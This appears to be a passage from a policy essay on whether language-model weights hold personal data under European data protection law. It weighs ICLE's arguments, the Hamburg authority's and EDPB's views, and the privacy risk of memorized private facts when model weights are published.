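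A low average can also hide serious harm to a few people. ICLE's point about repetition is sound for web data, but an organisation's own records can repeat a private fact many times, such as a patient's diagnosis in a family practice's notes.

ICLE also groups phone numbers with predictable text that models easily repeat. The digits of a phone number are not predictable, even when the words around them are. If a model completes "Contact me at" with a private person's correct number, it almost certainly learned that number from somewhere.

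Europeans also disagree about whether, legally, weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority has argued that large language models do not store personal data, so the GDPR applies to their training, inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Other scholars whom Brännvall and colleagues cite argue that a model is personal data if someone can extract memorized personal data from it by reasonable means. The EDPB agrees with them in substance, saying that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection, as long as someone can extract it.

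That position supports ICLE's worry about overreach, because if one person's data makes a model personal data, everyone who runs the model may need a legal basis for doing so. The EDPB's draft softens this by allowing the same model to count as anonymous for a user who has no reasonable way to identify anyone.

ICLE, a critic of regulation, concedes that no current safeguard guarantees that a model will not leak. It also accepts that verbatim copying is neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy risk, which is a strong argument against a length limit. Even a regulator that judged only outputs would need most of the evidence file, because it would have to know what the model reveals under realistic prompts.

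The two views lead to different results when a developer publishes the weights. A rule that covers only outputs works while a company runs the service, because the company can see what its model discloses and be held responsible for it. But if a woman's jealous former partner downloads the model and extracts the fact that she had an abortion, the output appears only on his computer. The rule would not apply to the developer, even though the former partner is the person she most needs protection from.
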